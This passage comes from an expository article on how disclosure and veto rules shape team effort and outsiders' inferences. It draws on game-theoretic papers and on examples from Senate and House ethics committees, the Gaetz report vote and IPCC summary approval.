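The ranking changes if each member's work raises their own chance of a 1 from 1/4 to 3/4 and doesn't affect the other member's chance. The table gives the highest cost of work at which both members are willing to work. It uses the equilibrium with concealment where there is one.

| Disclosure rule | Work helps only the other member | Work helps only oneself |
|---|---|---|
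| Unilateral | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss when members disagree | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Consensus | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Under consensus, each member gets 1 if both have a 1 and 3/7 otherwise, so members are rewarded for raising the chance of two 1s, no matter whose value their work improves. Under the unilateral rule, members care only about their own value. A member whose work improves only their own value is worse off under consensus, because the other member's veto sometimes hides the result and the observer overestimates a shirker's value when the team discloses nothing.

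Onuchic and Ramos prove this pattern for teams of any size. If effort improves only a member's own value, no rule supports full effort at higher effort costs than the unilateral rule. If effort improves only the other members' values, consensus supports full effort at higher costs than any rule that lets some member disclose alone. A member who can disclose alone always gets their own value, which their effort does not affect, so they will not work no matter how low the cost of effort is.

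They also consider mixtures of the two cases, in which shirking lowers the shirker's own chance of a 1 with probability $\alpha$ and the other member's chance with probability $1-\alpha$. In the example, the unilateral rule then supports effort if its cost is at most $\alpha/2$, while consensus supports it up to a cost of 3/14 for any $\alpha$. The unilateral rule is therefore better when $\alpha$ exceeds 3/7.

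Full disclosure is an equilibrium under every rule, and a consensus team that disclosed everything would reward effort in the same way as a team under the unilateral rule. When a member's effort helps that member, the unilateral rule is therefore at least as good as the others by the authors' measure, but it is strictly better than rules such as consensus only after the consistency test has removed their full-disclosure equilibria.

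### Effort on a shared component

Some work, such as work on a part of the product that everyone relies on, makes the members succeed or fail together. Suppose that if either member shirks, each member's value is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the other's. If both work, then half the time they share a single value, which is 1 with probability 3/4, and the other half of the time their values are drawn as if someone had shirked.

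Working raises a member's own average value from 1/2 to 5/8, so the unilateral rule supports work up to a cost of 1/8, while consensus supports it up to 3/16. When both members work, both have a 0 in half the cases where the team stays silent, so the no-disclosure belief is 1/4. When one shirks, a silent team is more likely to have a 1, and the accurate estimate would be 1/3. The observer doesn't know that a member shirked and still uses 1/4, which judges the shirker too harshly.

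Onuchic and Ramos prove that any rule under which nobody can disclose alone beats the unilateral rule if full effort makes the members' values correlated enough.

### How many votes to require

To find the best rule rather than just compare two, Onuchic and Ramos assume that each value is either high or low and that the members and the rule are symmetric. Under these assumptions, there is at most one equilibrium with concealment in which each member's recommendation depends only on their own value, and the rules can be ranked by the highest cost of effort at which everyone works.

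In a team of two, the only thing left to choose is how often the team discloses when the members disagree. The best answer depends on two features of the outcomes. One is $\rho$, the chance that both members have low values divided by the chance that exactly one does. The other is $\sigma$, the chance that a given member is the successful one when only one succeeds. Let $\bar\rho$ and $\bar\sigma$ be these figures when both work, and $\rho$ and $\sigma$ the figures when the given member shirks. If $\bar\rho<\rho$, the best rule is always either unilateral or consensus, and it is unilateral when

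$$\frac{\sigma}{\bar\sigma}\le\frac{1+\rho}{1+\bar\rho}.$$

In the example of the two members who help each other, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is about 1.11, so consensus is the best symmetric rule. When each member's work helps only themselves, the left side falls to 0.2 and the unilateral rule is best. If $\bar\rho>\rho$, the best rule may have the team disclose after some disagreements but not others.

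For larger teams, Onuchic and Ramos calculate the best number of votes numerically. In a team of ten, this number rises when effort correlates the members' values more strongly, and falls when more of the benefit goes to the person who makes the effort.

The best number can lie between the two extremes, even when a member's effort helps only the others. Suppose that each member of a committee of five has a 1 with probability 3/4 when everyone works. If one member shirks, this probability falls to 1/2 for each of the other four and stays at 3/4 for the shirker. All values are independent.

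| Votes needed to disclose | Chance of disclosure when all work | No-disclosure belief | Highest cost at which all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Requiring four votes for disclosure works best. If disclosure takes only one or two, a member with a 1 rarely needs more support than the others already provide. If it takes all five, somebody usually has a 0 even when everyone works, so much of the effort is wasted. Silence is then also so common that it barely lowers the observer's opinion of anyone.

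### Possible effort and actual effort

A rule ranks well by this measure if full effort is possible in some equilibrium, but the members may still not work. In the mutual-help example, suppose the team needs consensus, helping costs 0.2 and the observer expects no help. The no-disclosure belief is then 1/5. A member who starts helping alone gains only 0.1 before the cost, so neither member helping is also an equilibrium.

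The members can escape this equilibrium if they can talk. If both start helping while the belief stays at 1/5, each gets 0.45 after costs instead of 0.25. Neither will then stop, because stopping alone would yield only 0.35. The joint switch is self-enforcing, so the equilibrium without help is not coalition-proof. Under the unilateral rule, the same agreement would not be self-enforcing. But a consensus team could also be in a full-disclosure equilibrium, where members earn nothing directly from helping, as under the unilateral rule.

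The results also assume that the team can commit to its rule before anyone works. In the August 2023 version of the paper, Onuchic and Ramos defend this assumption by pointing to congressional committees, which adopt written rules at the start of each Congress, and to firms that establish a culture and governance early. They don't allow the team to commit to a list of outcomes it will disclose, because an outcome's value to someone's reputation is hard to measure and so hard to put in a contract.

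Commitment to the veto matters because members with good results will want to drop it once they see the outcome. If changing the rule also requires consensus, a colleague whose result is 0 will refuse, and the veto will stay in place. If a manager can overrule the veto and release everything, members who foresee this have no reason to help each other.

The observer also has to judge silence roughly as the theory says. The experiment by Avoyan and Onuchic had no effort stage, but its evaluators were much too lenient towards silent teams under the unilateral rule. Such leniency would weaken the reward for improving one's own result, since a failure would hurt a member less if the team stayed silent. It could even discourage members from helping each other, because a member with a 0 benefits from the leniency only if the other member also has a 0. A successful colleague would disclose the outcome.

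### Radical transparency and blameless reviews

Onuchic and Ramos compare the unilateral rule, under which outsiders always learn how each member did, to the "radical transparency" that some firms practise. They compare consensus, under which the team bears its failures collectively, to the "blameless postmortem", a review that technology companies use to understand why something went wrong. Their findings imply that transparency suits teams whose members work mostly for their own results, while shared blame suits teams whose members depend on one another's help.

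They quote the *Harvard Business Review* in support of each style. David Baldwin argues in *How to Win the Blame Game* (2001) that blame, used judiciously, "can prod people to put forth their best efforts". David de Cremer warns in *When Transparency Backfires, and How to Prevent It* (2016) that too much transparency can make employees less willing to help each other. These articles show that managers recognise both effects, but neither article tests whether a disclosure rule causes them.

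The comparison with blameless reviews is also loose. A blameless review reveals information about the causes of a failure, while a consensus team motivates its members by keeping failures from the observer. A company could do both by discussing a failure openly within the team and not disclosing it to outsiders, but the model covers only what outsiders learn.

Onuchic and Ramos suggest testing in the field whether cultures of accountability and blame are rarer where people's effort mostly benefits their colleagues. They leave the test to others because both the culture and the benefit to colleagues are hard to measure. Existing measures of corporate culture, for example, include transparency and accountability under "integrity", along with traits unrelated to who may speak for a team.

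## Deals with blockers: payments, side contracts and repeated decisions

A veto often hurts a member's successful colleagues more than it helps the member who uses it, so they have a reason to pay for that member's consent or promise a favour in return. Onuchic and Ramos exclude such deals from their model, where members can't pay one another and make only one decision together.

### Buying a colleague's consent

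A small example, not from the paper, illustrates the effect of payments. Three members each have a 0 or a 1, independently and with equal probability, and the team can disclose the outcome only if all three agree. Without payments, the team discloses only when all three have a 1, so after silence the observer believes that each member has a 1 with probability 3/7.

Suppose two members have a 1 and the third has a 0. With release, the first two gain 4/7 each and the third loses 3/7. The two can therefore together offer the third any amount between 3/7 and 8/7, and all three will be better off. If only one member has a 1, that member gains 4/7 from release but the other two lose a total of 6/7, so no deal is possible.

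An observer who expects such deals knows that the team now conceals only the outcomes with at most one 1. Each member has a 1 in one of those four outcomes, so after silence the observer's belief about each falls to 1/4, and the three beliefs add up to 3/4. A lone successful member now gains 3/4 from release and needs to pay the others only 1/4 each, so the team releases the outcomes with exactly one 1 too.

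| Deals the observer expects | Belief about each member | Team's total from silence | Outcomes the team would release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/7 | 9/7 | Two or three 1s |
| Deals when two members have a 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | At least one 1 |
| Deals when any member has a 1 | 0 | 0 | At least one 1 |

Payments restore unravelling because they make the team act like a single sender. Members who can pay one another release an outcome whenever it raises their total payoff:

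$$\sum_i \omega_i>\sum_i \omega_i^{ND}$$

The right-hand side is the average total among the outcomes the team conceals, so unravelling works as it did for the lone inventor. The same reasoning applies to other disclosure rules and longer scales of values, as long as members always make the deal that gives them the highest total.

The price of a veto that members can sell falls from 3/7 to 1/4 to 0. In the last row of the table, a member with a 0 also gets 0 from silence, so colleagues can release their good results without paying. The veto then also stops rewarding members for helping one another, because each gets their own value whatever the others' results.

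This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that bargaining costs nothing. At a belief of 1/4, a lone success adds only 1/4 to the team's total, so if arranging a deal costs the team 0.3, unravelling can stop there. Two members with a 0 could also prevent the deal by each holding out for most of the gain.

The second assumption is that members can enforce the payments. Once the team releases the evidence, the successful members no longer need their colleague's consent and may refuse to pay. If they pay first, the colleague can take the money and still block the release.

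The third is that the observer knows about the deals. If the observer doesn't know about them, the belief stays at 3/7 and the team releases outcomes with two or three 1s. A member's average payoff is then about 0.59, compared with 0.5 when the observer judges correctly, so the team has a reason to hide its deals. However, an observer who saw the team release half its outcomes instead of one in eight might well become suspicious.

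### Promises before a committee votes

When release needs fewer votes than consensus, its opponents can make offers too. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) studies a committee of $n$ members that adopts a reform if at least $k$ of them vote for it. Member $i$ gains $u_i$ from the reform, which is negative for opponents, and the total gain is positive. Before the vote, members promise one another payments that depend on whether the reform passes. Each member then votes for whichever result leaves them better off.

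Any coalition can revise the promises together before the vote, but it may reduce a promise only if the recipient joins the coalition and gains from the change. Lazrak and Zhang look for promises that no coalition can profitably revise, which is Aumann's strong test with this restriction added. If $r_i$ is the net payment that member $i$ receives when the reform passes, and nobody promises anything if it fails, the condition is

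$$\sum_{i\in C}(u_i+r_i)\ge 0\quad\text{for every coalition } C \text{ of at least } n-k+1 \text{ members.}$$

If a coalition large enough to block the reform would lose from it in total, the members who would lose could pay the rest to vote no.

Lazrak and Zhang prove that suitable promises always exist and that the reform always passes. If it were going to fail, the whole committee could agree on payments that left everyone better off with the reform. To narrow down the possible payments, they assume that members keep the total as small as they can, but more than one set of payments can still qualify. Their numerical examples show why. In the table, a negative payment is one the member makes.

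| Votes needed | Gains from the reform | Possible net payments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | −2, −1, 10 | 2, 1, −3 |
| 2 of 3 | −2, −1, 10 | 3, 0, −3 or 0, 3, −3 |
| 3 of 4 | −5, 1, 2, 10 | 3, 1, 0, −4 or 4, 0, 0, −4 |

In the first row, each opponent can block alone, so the supporter has to cover each one's loss exactly. In the second row, the supporter needs only one more vote but still pays 3, enough to cover both opponents' losses. If the supporter paid only 2, to cover the first opponent's loss, the second would still lose 1 and could offer the first less than 1 to vote no. The payments are not unique, partly because the two opponents can share the 3 units in several ways. Several supporters can also divide the cost differently.

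The reform in the last row already has the three votes it needs. But two members are enough to block it, and the opponent, who would lose 5, could offer the second member, who would gain 1, slightly more than that to vote no. Together the pair would lose 4 from the reform, so the stronger supporters promise them 4. In one version, part of this goes to the second member, who already wanted the reform. In general, members who gain more pay members who gain less, and the recipients can include lukewarm supporters.

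If the strongest supporter in that committee gained 3 instead of 10, the total would rise to 4.5. Supporters who paid 4 would keep so little of their gain that the opponent could tempt them too.

Without the rule against withdrawing promises, there may not even be a Nash equilibrium. Lazrak and Zhang show this for a majority vote on a reform from which the three members gain −3, 2 and 2. If nobody promises anything, the opponent can pay a supporter 2.5 to defeat the reform. If promises secure everyone's vote, no single vote matters, so someone who has promised a payment can withdraw it without changing the result.

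In the three-member team with two 1s and a belief of 3/7, the gains from release are 4/7, 4/7 and −3/7. Under Lazrak and Zhang's condition, the smallest total payment is 3/7, and the two successful members can split it equally or one of them can pay it all. Unlike the gains from a reform, which are fixed, the gains from release depend on what the observer infers when the team stays silent. Each deal benefits the team when it is made, but if the observer expects such deals, they don't raise the team's average payoff.

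### Paying people to keep documents back

Deals can also suppress evidence that each person is free to release. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2000) models parties to a contract who all know what happened between them, while the court knows only what their documents show. The parties first agree on a contract that sets the payments the court will order for each set of documents. They do business, and then each party decides which of their own documents to submit.

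Suppose three parties want party 3 to pay 1 to each of the others if event A happens, and nothing if event B happens. The only available document is a signed statement that A happened, which each party can produce even if it is false. Under their contract, the court orders the payments if at least two parties submit the statement. It is then a Nash equilibrium for all three to submit it after A and for none to submit it after B, because no single party can change the result.

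But parties 2 and 3 can make a side contract. After A, party 3 offers party 2 a payment of 1.5 if neither of them submits the statement. Party 2 gets 1.5 instead of 1, party 3 pays 1.5 instead of 2, and party 1 gets nothing.

Bull and Watson therefore adapt the 1987 coalition-proofness test to contracts that a court or someone else will enforce. In the original test, a smaller group might abandon a joint deviation, but a side contract can prevent this with a large enough fine. The parties can also divide any gain as they like, so it is enough to check whether a coalition could raise its total award by changing which documents its members submit. Bull and Watson call a plan that passes this test "impervious to side contracting".

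A plan that relies only on documents available after both events can't pass the test unless the court orders the same payments after both. The proof considers a mixed set of documents, in which party 1 submits what the plan requires after B and the others submit what it requires after A:

1. After A, party 1 could bring about this mixture alone, so it must not give party 1 more than the planned award for A.
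2. After B, the other parties could bring it about together, so it must not raise their total award. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, it must give party 1 at least the planned award for B.
3. Party 1's award for A is therefore at least as high as the award for B. Swapping A and B gives the reverse, so the two awards are equal.

Documents that exist only after one of the events are more useful, but it matters who holds them. Suppose a finished product exists only after A, and the contract requires party 1 to pay party 2 after A. Party 2 will show the product if it has it, but if only party 1 has it, party 1 will hide it. The contract can still work if party 1 holds another document that exists only after B, because the court can order payment unless party 1 produces that document. As in unravelling, the court then counts the missing document against party 1, who would have wanted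 to show it.

Bull and Watson's main theorem, the Full Disclosure Result, is that if any plan impervious to side contracting can achieve a set of payments, so can a plan in which everyone submits every document they have. This simplifies the search for workable contracts. They also show that who holds a document doesn't matter if each party can force the others to hand over copies, because whoever benefits from the document will then submit it.

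These results assume that side contracts cost nothing to write and are always enforced. If courts refused to enforce agreements to suppress evidence, those agreements would be riskier, and more contracts might then work as intended.

### When informants can only talk to each other

Even without payments, people who advise a decision maker may agree on a common story. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari 2022) applies the 1987 test to advisers who can discuss their plans but not commit to them. A manager must approve or reject a project, and should approve it if its value is zero or more. The advisers know the value and can misreport it, but a bigger lie reduces their payoff more. Vaccari looks for arrangements in which all the advisers tell the truth and the manager always makes the right choice.

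A lone adviser who favours approval will exaggerate when the project is only slightly bad. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the adviser, and lying reduces the adviser's payoff by the gap between the report and the true value. If the true value is −0.3, an adviser who reports 0.1 loses 0.4 by lying but gains 1 from approval.

The manager could privately ask two advisers who both favour approval, and reject the project if their reports differ. Neither can then gain by lying alone, but they can agree beforehand that both will report 0.1. This agreement is self-enforcing, because the manager would reject the project if either adviser broke it. Asking them in turn and in public doesn't help, since the second adviser can repeat the first one's lie.

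An effective method is to consult two advisers with opposite interests in turn, letting the second hear the first's report. Suppose the first adviser favours approval and the second favours rejection. If the first reports a negative value, the manager rejects the project. If the first reports zero or more, the manager approves it unless the second reports −1 or lower.

The threshold of −1 deters false objections. If the true value is 0.2, reporting −1 reduces the second adviser's payoff by 1.2, while rejection adds only 1. If the true value is −0.3 and the first adviser has lied, the same report reduces the second adviser's payoff by only 0.7, so the second adviser will expose the lie. The first adviser foresees this and tells the truth, so the second has no reason to lie either.

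The two advisers want opposite decisions, so they have nothing to agree on, and the arrangement passes Aumann's stronger test. But Vaccari's result covers only talk, not bribes. If approval were worth 3 to the first adviser, that adviser could pay the second 2 to let a false report of 0.1 stand. Both would gain if they could enforce the deal.

### Punishing a coalition in later decisions

People who will meet again can reward or punish one another through later decisions, without a court. Ali and Liu (2026) illustrate this in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* with three people choosing roommates each month. The problem is much like the partner game that had no coalition-proof equilibrium. Only two can share a room. Each person gets 3 from living with their favourite, 2 from living with the other person and 1 from living alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann.

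If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both do better together. But the three can expect that, if those two move in together this month, Ann and Carol will share from next month on and Bella will live alone. If $\delta$ is the weight on the future, Bella stays with Ann as long as

$$(1-\delta)\cdot 3+\delta\cdot 1\le 2,$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. Carol goes unpunished and in fact ends up with her favourite roommate. Since a pair needs both members' agreement, it is enough to deter Bella. The punishment is credible because a similar threat against Ann keeps Ann and Carol together.

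Ali and Liu call a plan a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition can ever gain by departing from it for one period, given how play would continue. They count every departure by a coalition, including those that some of its members would abandon. A version that uses the 1987 test gives the same range of payoffs when players are patient enough.

In a repeated game, patient players can sustain almost any result that gives each person more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them, unless some players' payoffs always rise and fall together. Those players can't be set against each other, because punishing one also punishes the rest of them.

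### Why secret payments matter

Members of a breakaway coalition could use payments to share the gains. Ali and Liu find that whether such payments hold the coalition together depends on whether outsiders can see who paid whom. In their example, a firm buys up to 10 units a period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs nothing to make, and either supplier can provide all 10. In a single period, the suppliers undercut each other until the firm keeps the whole $10.

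In repeated play with $\delta=2/3$, the firm can keep $4 and pay each supplier $3. Suppose the firm and one supplier break away:

1. If the firm takes at least $4 that period, the suppliers get nothing from then on. The supplier who broke away gets at most $6 once, which averages $2 a period after weighting, less than the original $3.
2. If the firm takes less than $4, the others ignore the episode. The firm has lost money and gained nothing.

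One of the two therefore always loses by breaking away. But the plan fails if the other supplier can't see how they split the money. Suppose the suppliers get nothing from then on after any breakaway. The firm and its partner would both gain if the firm secretly gave its partner the whole $10 for one period, which averages $3.33, and then kept everything itself, which averages $6.67. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan solves the problem, because a coalition that can pay secretly can always secure as much in total as if it were one person.

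The supplementary analysis applies this to people who repeatedly negotiate over a surplus when some of them have a veto. In a single negotiation, the veto players take everything. Repetition can support a more equal division, but secret payments once again let the veto players take everything.

Ali and Liu also use the theory to ask who benefits when everyone can see past wages. If wages are public and people are patient, workers can bargain collectively by refusing tempting private offers, or firms can hold wages down by agreeing not to poach. Almost any division of the surplus is then possible. If only the employer and the employee know a wage, both kinds of agreement break down. Identical workers then each earn between what the last worker hired adds and what one more worker would add.

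For example, suppose three workers add 10, 9 and 8, and a fourth would add 7. With private wages, the workers get between 21 and 24 of the total 27, so they have little to gain from transparency and firms have a lot. If the workers instead add 10, 5 and 1, and a fourth would add 0.5, they get at most 3 of 16 and have much more to gain. The model shows which side transparency could help, but not whether that side would manage to organise. Ali and Liu contrast this model with an earlier bargaining model in which wage transparency hurts workers.

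The value of a promise also depends on who can renegotiate it. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study long-term relationships that insiders negotiate without outsiders. Insiders' promises to outsiders can't last beyond the next renegotiation. If the insiders renegotiate every period, they have to pay outsiders directly instead of promising later rewards. A blocker who is an outsider would therefore do well to ask for immediate payment.

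### Holding back a veto

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) uses a model of consensus to show that a member may let an unwelcome proposal pass because blocking it would put future cooperation at risk. Two members take turns proposing. A proposal of size $x$ gives its proposer $x$ and reduces the other member's payoff by $x$, while a veto lowers the payoff of the member who uses it by $c$. In a single round, the other member therefore accepts any proposal of size up to $c$.

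Now suppose that after a veto, members pass only empty proposals from then on. A member who gives way today can make a demand of the same size tomorrow, so they will accept proposals up to $c(1+\delta)$. With $c=0.5$ and $\delta=0.8$, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The threat is weak if proposers can moderate their demands. After a veto, the next proposer could ask for 0.5 instead of nothing, and the other member would accept. The proposer prefers this to the punishment, so the punishment would not happen, and members have less reason to accept 0.9. Restricting proposals to the original demand or an empty one restores the threat but makes compromise impossible.

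Van Elteren and Kleshnina also examine the Antarctic Treaty's consultative meetings, where any voting state present can block a measure. They compare 366 working papers submitted since 1991. Proposals to revise existing arrangements were adopted at the meeting that received them 80% of the time, compared with only 38% for proposals for new arrangements. This fits the idea that requiring consensus makes new commitments harder to agree on, though revisions may also be less controversial. The records can't show how often a state held back a veto for the sake of future cooperation, because a state that stands aside may support the proposal, oppose it mildly or fear the consequences of blocking it.

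In the team disclosure game, a threat to block a colleague's future releases has limited force. As long as the observer knows how the team behaves, extra vetoes leave each member's average payoff unchanged, because the observer then judges silence less harshly.

The threat to block works if the observer doesn't notice the change in what the team discloses. Suppose the team has been disclosing everything, so the observer takes silence to mean that everyone has a 0. A member with a 0 then loses nothing by blocking a colleague's 1, and the colleague gets 0 instead of 1.

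## Release rules in real committees and chains of approval

The team disclosure game assumes that the observer knows the disclosure rule, and US Senate committees nearly meet this assumption. The Senate requires each committee to adopt written rules and print them in the Congressional Record at the start of every two-year Congress. The preface to the Senate Rules Committee's *Authority and Rules of Senate Committees, 2017–2018* (2017) traces this requirement to a 1970 proposal by Senator Jacob Javits, who wanted to give "notice to all the world as to our procedures".

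Onuchic and Ramos take three examples from that volume, which appear to show majority, consensus and unilateral rules. They say that the Special Committee on Aging needs a majority to print its findings, and that the Commerce Committee needs both its chairman and its ranking minority member (the leader of the smaller party on the committee) to authorise the broadcast of a hearing. They also say that the Select Committee on Ethics lets either its chairman or its vice chairman release reports. The original text supports the first two descriptions but not the third.

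### Three Senate committees

The Aging Committee had 17 members in 2017–18. According to the Congressional Record's *Special Committee on Aging Rules of Procedure* (2017), it could print findings and recommendations only if a majority approved, so it took nine members to either publish or block a report. If members vote individually, the committee's silence should count slightly against each of them. If a party with nine seats always votes as a bloc, it acts as a leader, and silence should count heavily against its members and not at all against the other eight.

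The same committee has different rules for other documents. Both the chairman and the ranking member must approve the release of closed-session records. Staff background papers require only prior consultation with the minority's staff, and carry a notice that the committee has not adopted them as findings. An outsider must therefore know what kind of document is missing to work out who could have blocked it. The Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging Rules of Procedure* (2025), printed for the Congress that sits until January 2027, keeps all these rules.

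The Commerce rule also matches its description. The Congressional Record's *Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation Rules of Procedure* (2017) lets either the chairman or the ranking minority member veto a broadcast, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rule I—Meetings of the Committee* has the same provision. In the model, silence should count against these two members and not affect how anyone else is judged.

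But the rule covers hearings that the public can already attend, and the two leaders may decide about cameras before any witness has spoken. If they do, a refusal can't reveal much about the testimony. It also hides little for long, because the Senate requires committees to post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days.

The Senate Ethics Committee has six members, three from each party. The Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Ethics Rules of Procedure* (2025) requires the committee's authorisation to release any report that expresses its findings. The chairman or vice chairman, acting alone, may release a "determination", but only one that he or she has the authority to make. The committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) dates the last revision to November 1999, so the same text applied in 2017–18.

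After a full investigation, at least four committee members must vote to issue a report, so either party can prevent one. The committee must then publish the report unless at least four members vote to keep it confidential, so either party can also force publication.

The last column of the table gives the observer's belief about each member after silence, assuming each member's value is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A belief of 0.50 means no blame.

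| Decision | Smallest blocking coalitions | Matching rule | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging: print findings | Any nine of 17 | Majority | 0.40 |
| Commerce: broadcast a hearing | The chairman, or the ranking member | Consensus between the two | 0.33 for these two, 0.50 for the rest |
| Ethics: issue a report | Any three of six | Four-of-six | 0.38 |
| Ethics: publish an issued report | Any four of six | Three-of-six | 0.27 |

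If either leader of the Ethics Committee could release reports alone, an observer should think the worst of both when a report stays secret. Under the actual rule, neither leader has that power, so silence is much weaker evidence about them. Outsiders can misunderstand a rule even when it is public. Onuchic and Ramos study disclosure and had the rulebook, but they misread this one, and most voters are unlikely to do better.

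Outsiders also rarely know at which stage a complaint to this committee ended. The chairman and vice chairman can together dismiss a complaint that lacks substantial merit, and four members can approve a private letter of admonition. NOTUS's *The Senate Ethics Committee Once Again Finds Nothing to Sanction* (2026) reports that the committee reviewed 181 alleged violations in 2025 and issued neither a letter of admonition nor a disciplinary sanction. It had not imposed a disciplinary sanction for nearly two decades. This record could result from weak complaints or from parties protecting their own members, so, as in Dye's model, the observer can't be sure there was any evidence to disclose.

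### The House report on Matt Gaetz

In November 2024, it was public knowledge that the House Ethics Committee had a report on its investigation of Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican. Gaetz resigned from the House shortly after Donald Trump announced him as the nominee for attorney general, and several Republican senators wanted to read the report before deciding whether to confirm him.

The committee had five members from each party and needed a majority to release the report, so any six members could release it and any five could block it. When each party votes as a bloc, such a committee acts like a two-member team that needs consensus.

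Axios' *House Ethics Committee votes against releasing Matt Gaetz report* (2024) cites a person familiar with the vote who said the members split along party lines on 20 November. The report stayed secret, and Gaetz later withdrew from consideration.

Democrats then tried to bypass the committee. A majority of the whole House could have ordered the release, so five committee members could block it only as long as the House left the decision to them. JURIST's *US House blocks release of ethics report on former congressman Matt Gaetz* (2024) reports that the House voted against their two resolutions on 5 December, by 206–198 and 204–198. The majority voted to refer the matter back to the committee, according to NTD's *House Blocks Democrat-Led Push to Force Release of Gaetz Ethics Report* (2024). The House Ethics Committee's *Statement of the Committee on Ethics Regarding Representative Matt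 Gaetz* (2024), issued the same day, said only that members were still discussing the matter.

The committee voted again in December, this time to release the report. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that two Republicans, Dave Joyce and Andrew Garbarino, had joined the five Democrats. The chairman, Michael Guest, and two other Republicans opposed release but were two votes short of a blocking coalition. On 23 December Gaetz sued to stop publication, and the committee released the report the same day. The report accused him of regularly paying for sex, having sex with a 17-year-old and using illegal drugs between 2017 and 2019. Gaetz denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department had earlier investigated him without bringing charges.

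The opponents said that the committee had lost jurisdiction when Gaetz resigned. Guest wrote in a dissent attached to the report that they did not challenge its findings. WBHM's *House panel releases report on sexual misconduct allegations against Matt Gaetz* quotes his statement in the dissent that the committee had not released a report on a former member since 2006.

If this was their real reason, their refusal revealed nothing about Gaetz, because they would have blocked a report on anyone who had left the House, whatever it contained. In the model, members instead block because of how the evidence would affect them. An observer in November could not tell which explanation was right, and people who wanted to protect Gaetz could have given the same procedural reason.

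The size of the opposition decided both votes. The committee and its release rule stayed the same, but the number of opponents fell from five to three. Neither Joyce nor Garbarino explained the switch to Axios. The votes also don't test how outsiders interpret a committee's silence, because the press reported the same day which party had blocked the release.

### Leaks, dissents and known votes

In the Gaetz case, outsiders had several sources of information that the model leaves out. After the November vote, Republican lawmakers told Axios that they expected the findings to leak. In a second statement under the same title, released with the report, the House Ethics Committee condemned unauthorised disclosures but noted that its rules allowed witnesses to describe their conversations with investigators. A coalition that could block the official report therefore could not stop witnesses from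 talking.

A leak lets one member disclose without the others' consent. Suppose two members each have a 0 or a 1, as before, and need consensus to disclose, but either can leak the full evidence, which lowers the leaker's own payoff by $c$. Without leaks, the observer values silence at 1/3. A member with a 1 whose colleague blocks the release would then gain 2/3 by leaking, before subtracting $c$, and so will leak if $c$ is below 2/3. If the observer expects leaks, silence means that both members have a 0, and the gain from leaking rises to 1. When $c$ is between 2/3 and 1, leaking is therefore worthwhile only if the observer expects it.

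This calculation holds only if the leak is as verifiable as an official release. Anonymous accounts often aren't, and the committee complained that much of the reporting on its work was inaccurate. An account that nobody can check is closer to ordinary talk than to evidence, so it won't necessarily restore unravelling.

Secret votes can also become public. The committee's December vote was secret, according to OPB's *House Ethics Committee accuses Gaetz of 'regularly' paying for sex with women* (2024), but Axios soon named the members on each side. Once votes are public, a veto no longer protects members with poor results.

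Suppose the two-member team publishes each member's recommendation. If only members with a 0 refuse disclosure, refusing reveals the 0. A member with a 0 therefore does at least as well by recommending disclosure, and does better if a colleague's refusal keeps the evidence hidden, because the observer may then credit that member with a 1. Both members recommend disclosure, and unravelling returns. Because recommendations now affect reputations directly, a member's recommendation may no longer match what that member wants the team to do.

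Dissents let members separate themselves from a decision, but they are easier to publish when a member opposes releasing a report than when a member opposes withholding it. The Senate Ethics Committee's rules give every member a reasonable opportunity to include separate views in a report, and Guest likewise had a published report to which a dissent could be attached. If the report is withheld, a member who disagrees must speak to the press instead, where confidentiality rules may limit what they can say. Outsiders therefore have more trouble learning who opposed the decision when a report is withheld, which is also when they have to guess what the evidence contains.

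### Approval line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member governments, publishes assessments of climate research. Scientists write the long chapters and draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary with the scientists and approve it line by line, but they accept the chapters without negotiating each line.

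Under the IPCC's procedures, governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request. A single government therefore has no absolute legal veto over a report, but delegates usually reword or drop a sentence if someone continues to object to it. The authors also have a check, because the summary must stay consistent with the chapters, so governments can remove a finding more easily than they can insert one the authors reject.

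The April 2014 session in Berlin to approve the report on reducing emissions shows how this can change a text. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that delegates rejected wording that conflicted with their positions in climate negotiations. To get the section on international cooperation approved, the authors had to remove anything that made any government uncomfortable, which was almost three quarters of the text. Governments also failed to agree on figures that grouped countries by income, and the summary did not include them.

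The published summary was shorter and vaguer, but the full chapter remained available, and the accompanying technical summary still grouped emissions by income. The governments had made the findings less prominent without keeping them secret. An expert could find the omissions by comparing the documents, but a minister who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect them.

Line-by-line approval fits the model badly, because the model's team discloses everything or nothing, and the observer notices when it discloses nothing. Line-by-line approval is closer to a series of redaction decisions in which delegates can trade one sentence for another. Vetoes prevent the cycles that can arise with several options, but they favour whatever happens when delegates don't agree, which here is usually deletion.

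The model predicts that when every member of a large group can block, silence reveals very little about any one of them. This seems to apply to the IPCC, where a reader who notices a missing sentence can't easily tell which of the many governments objected, so a government risks little by objecting. The Berlin session illustrates this reasoning but doesn't test it, because nobody can observe what the same delegates would have done if the IPCC had published every objection.

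### Evidence that passes through several hands

In many organisations, people approve a document one after another. An analyst's report might go to a head of department, then a senior official, then the minister. Anyone along the way can stop it, so the chain works like a consensus rule.

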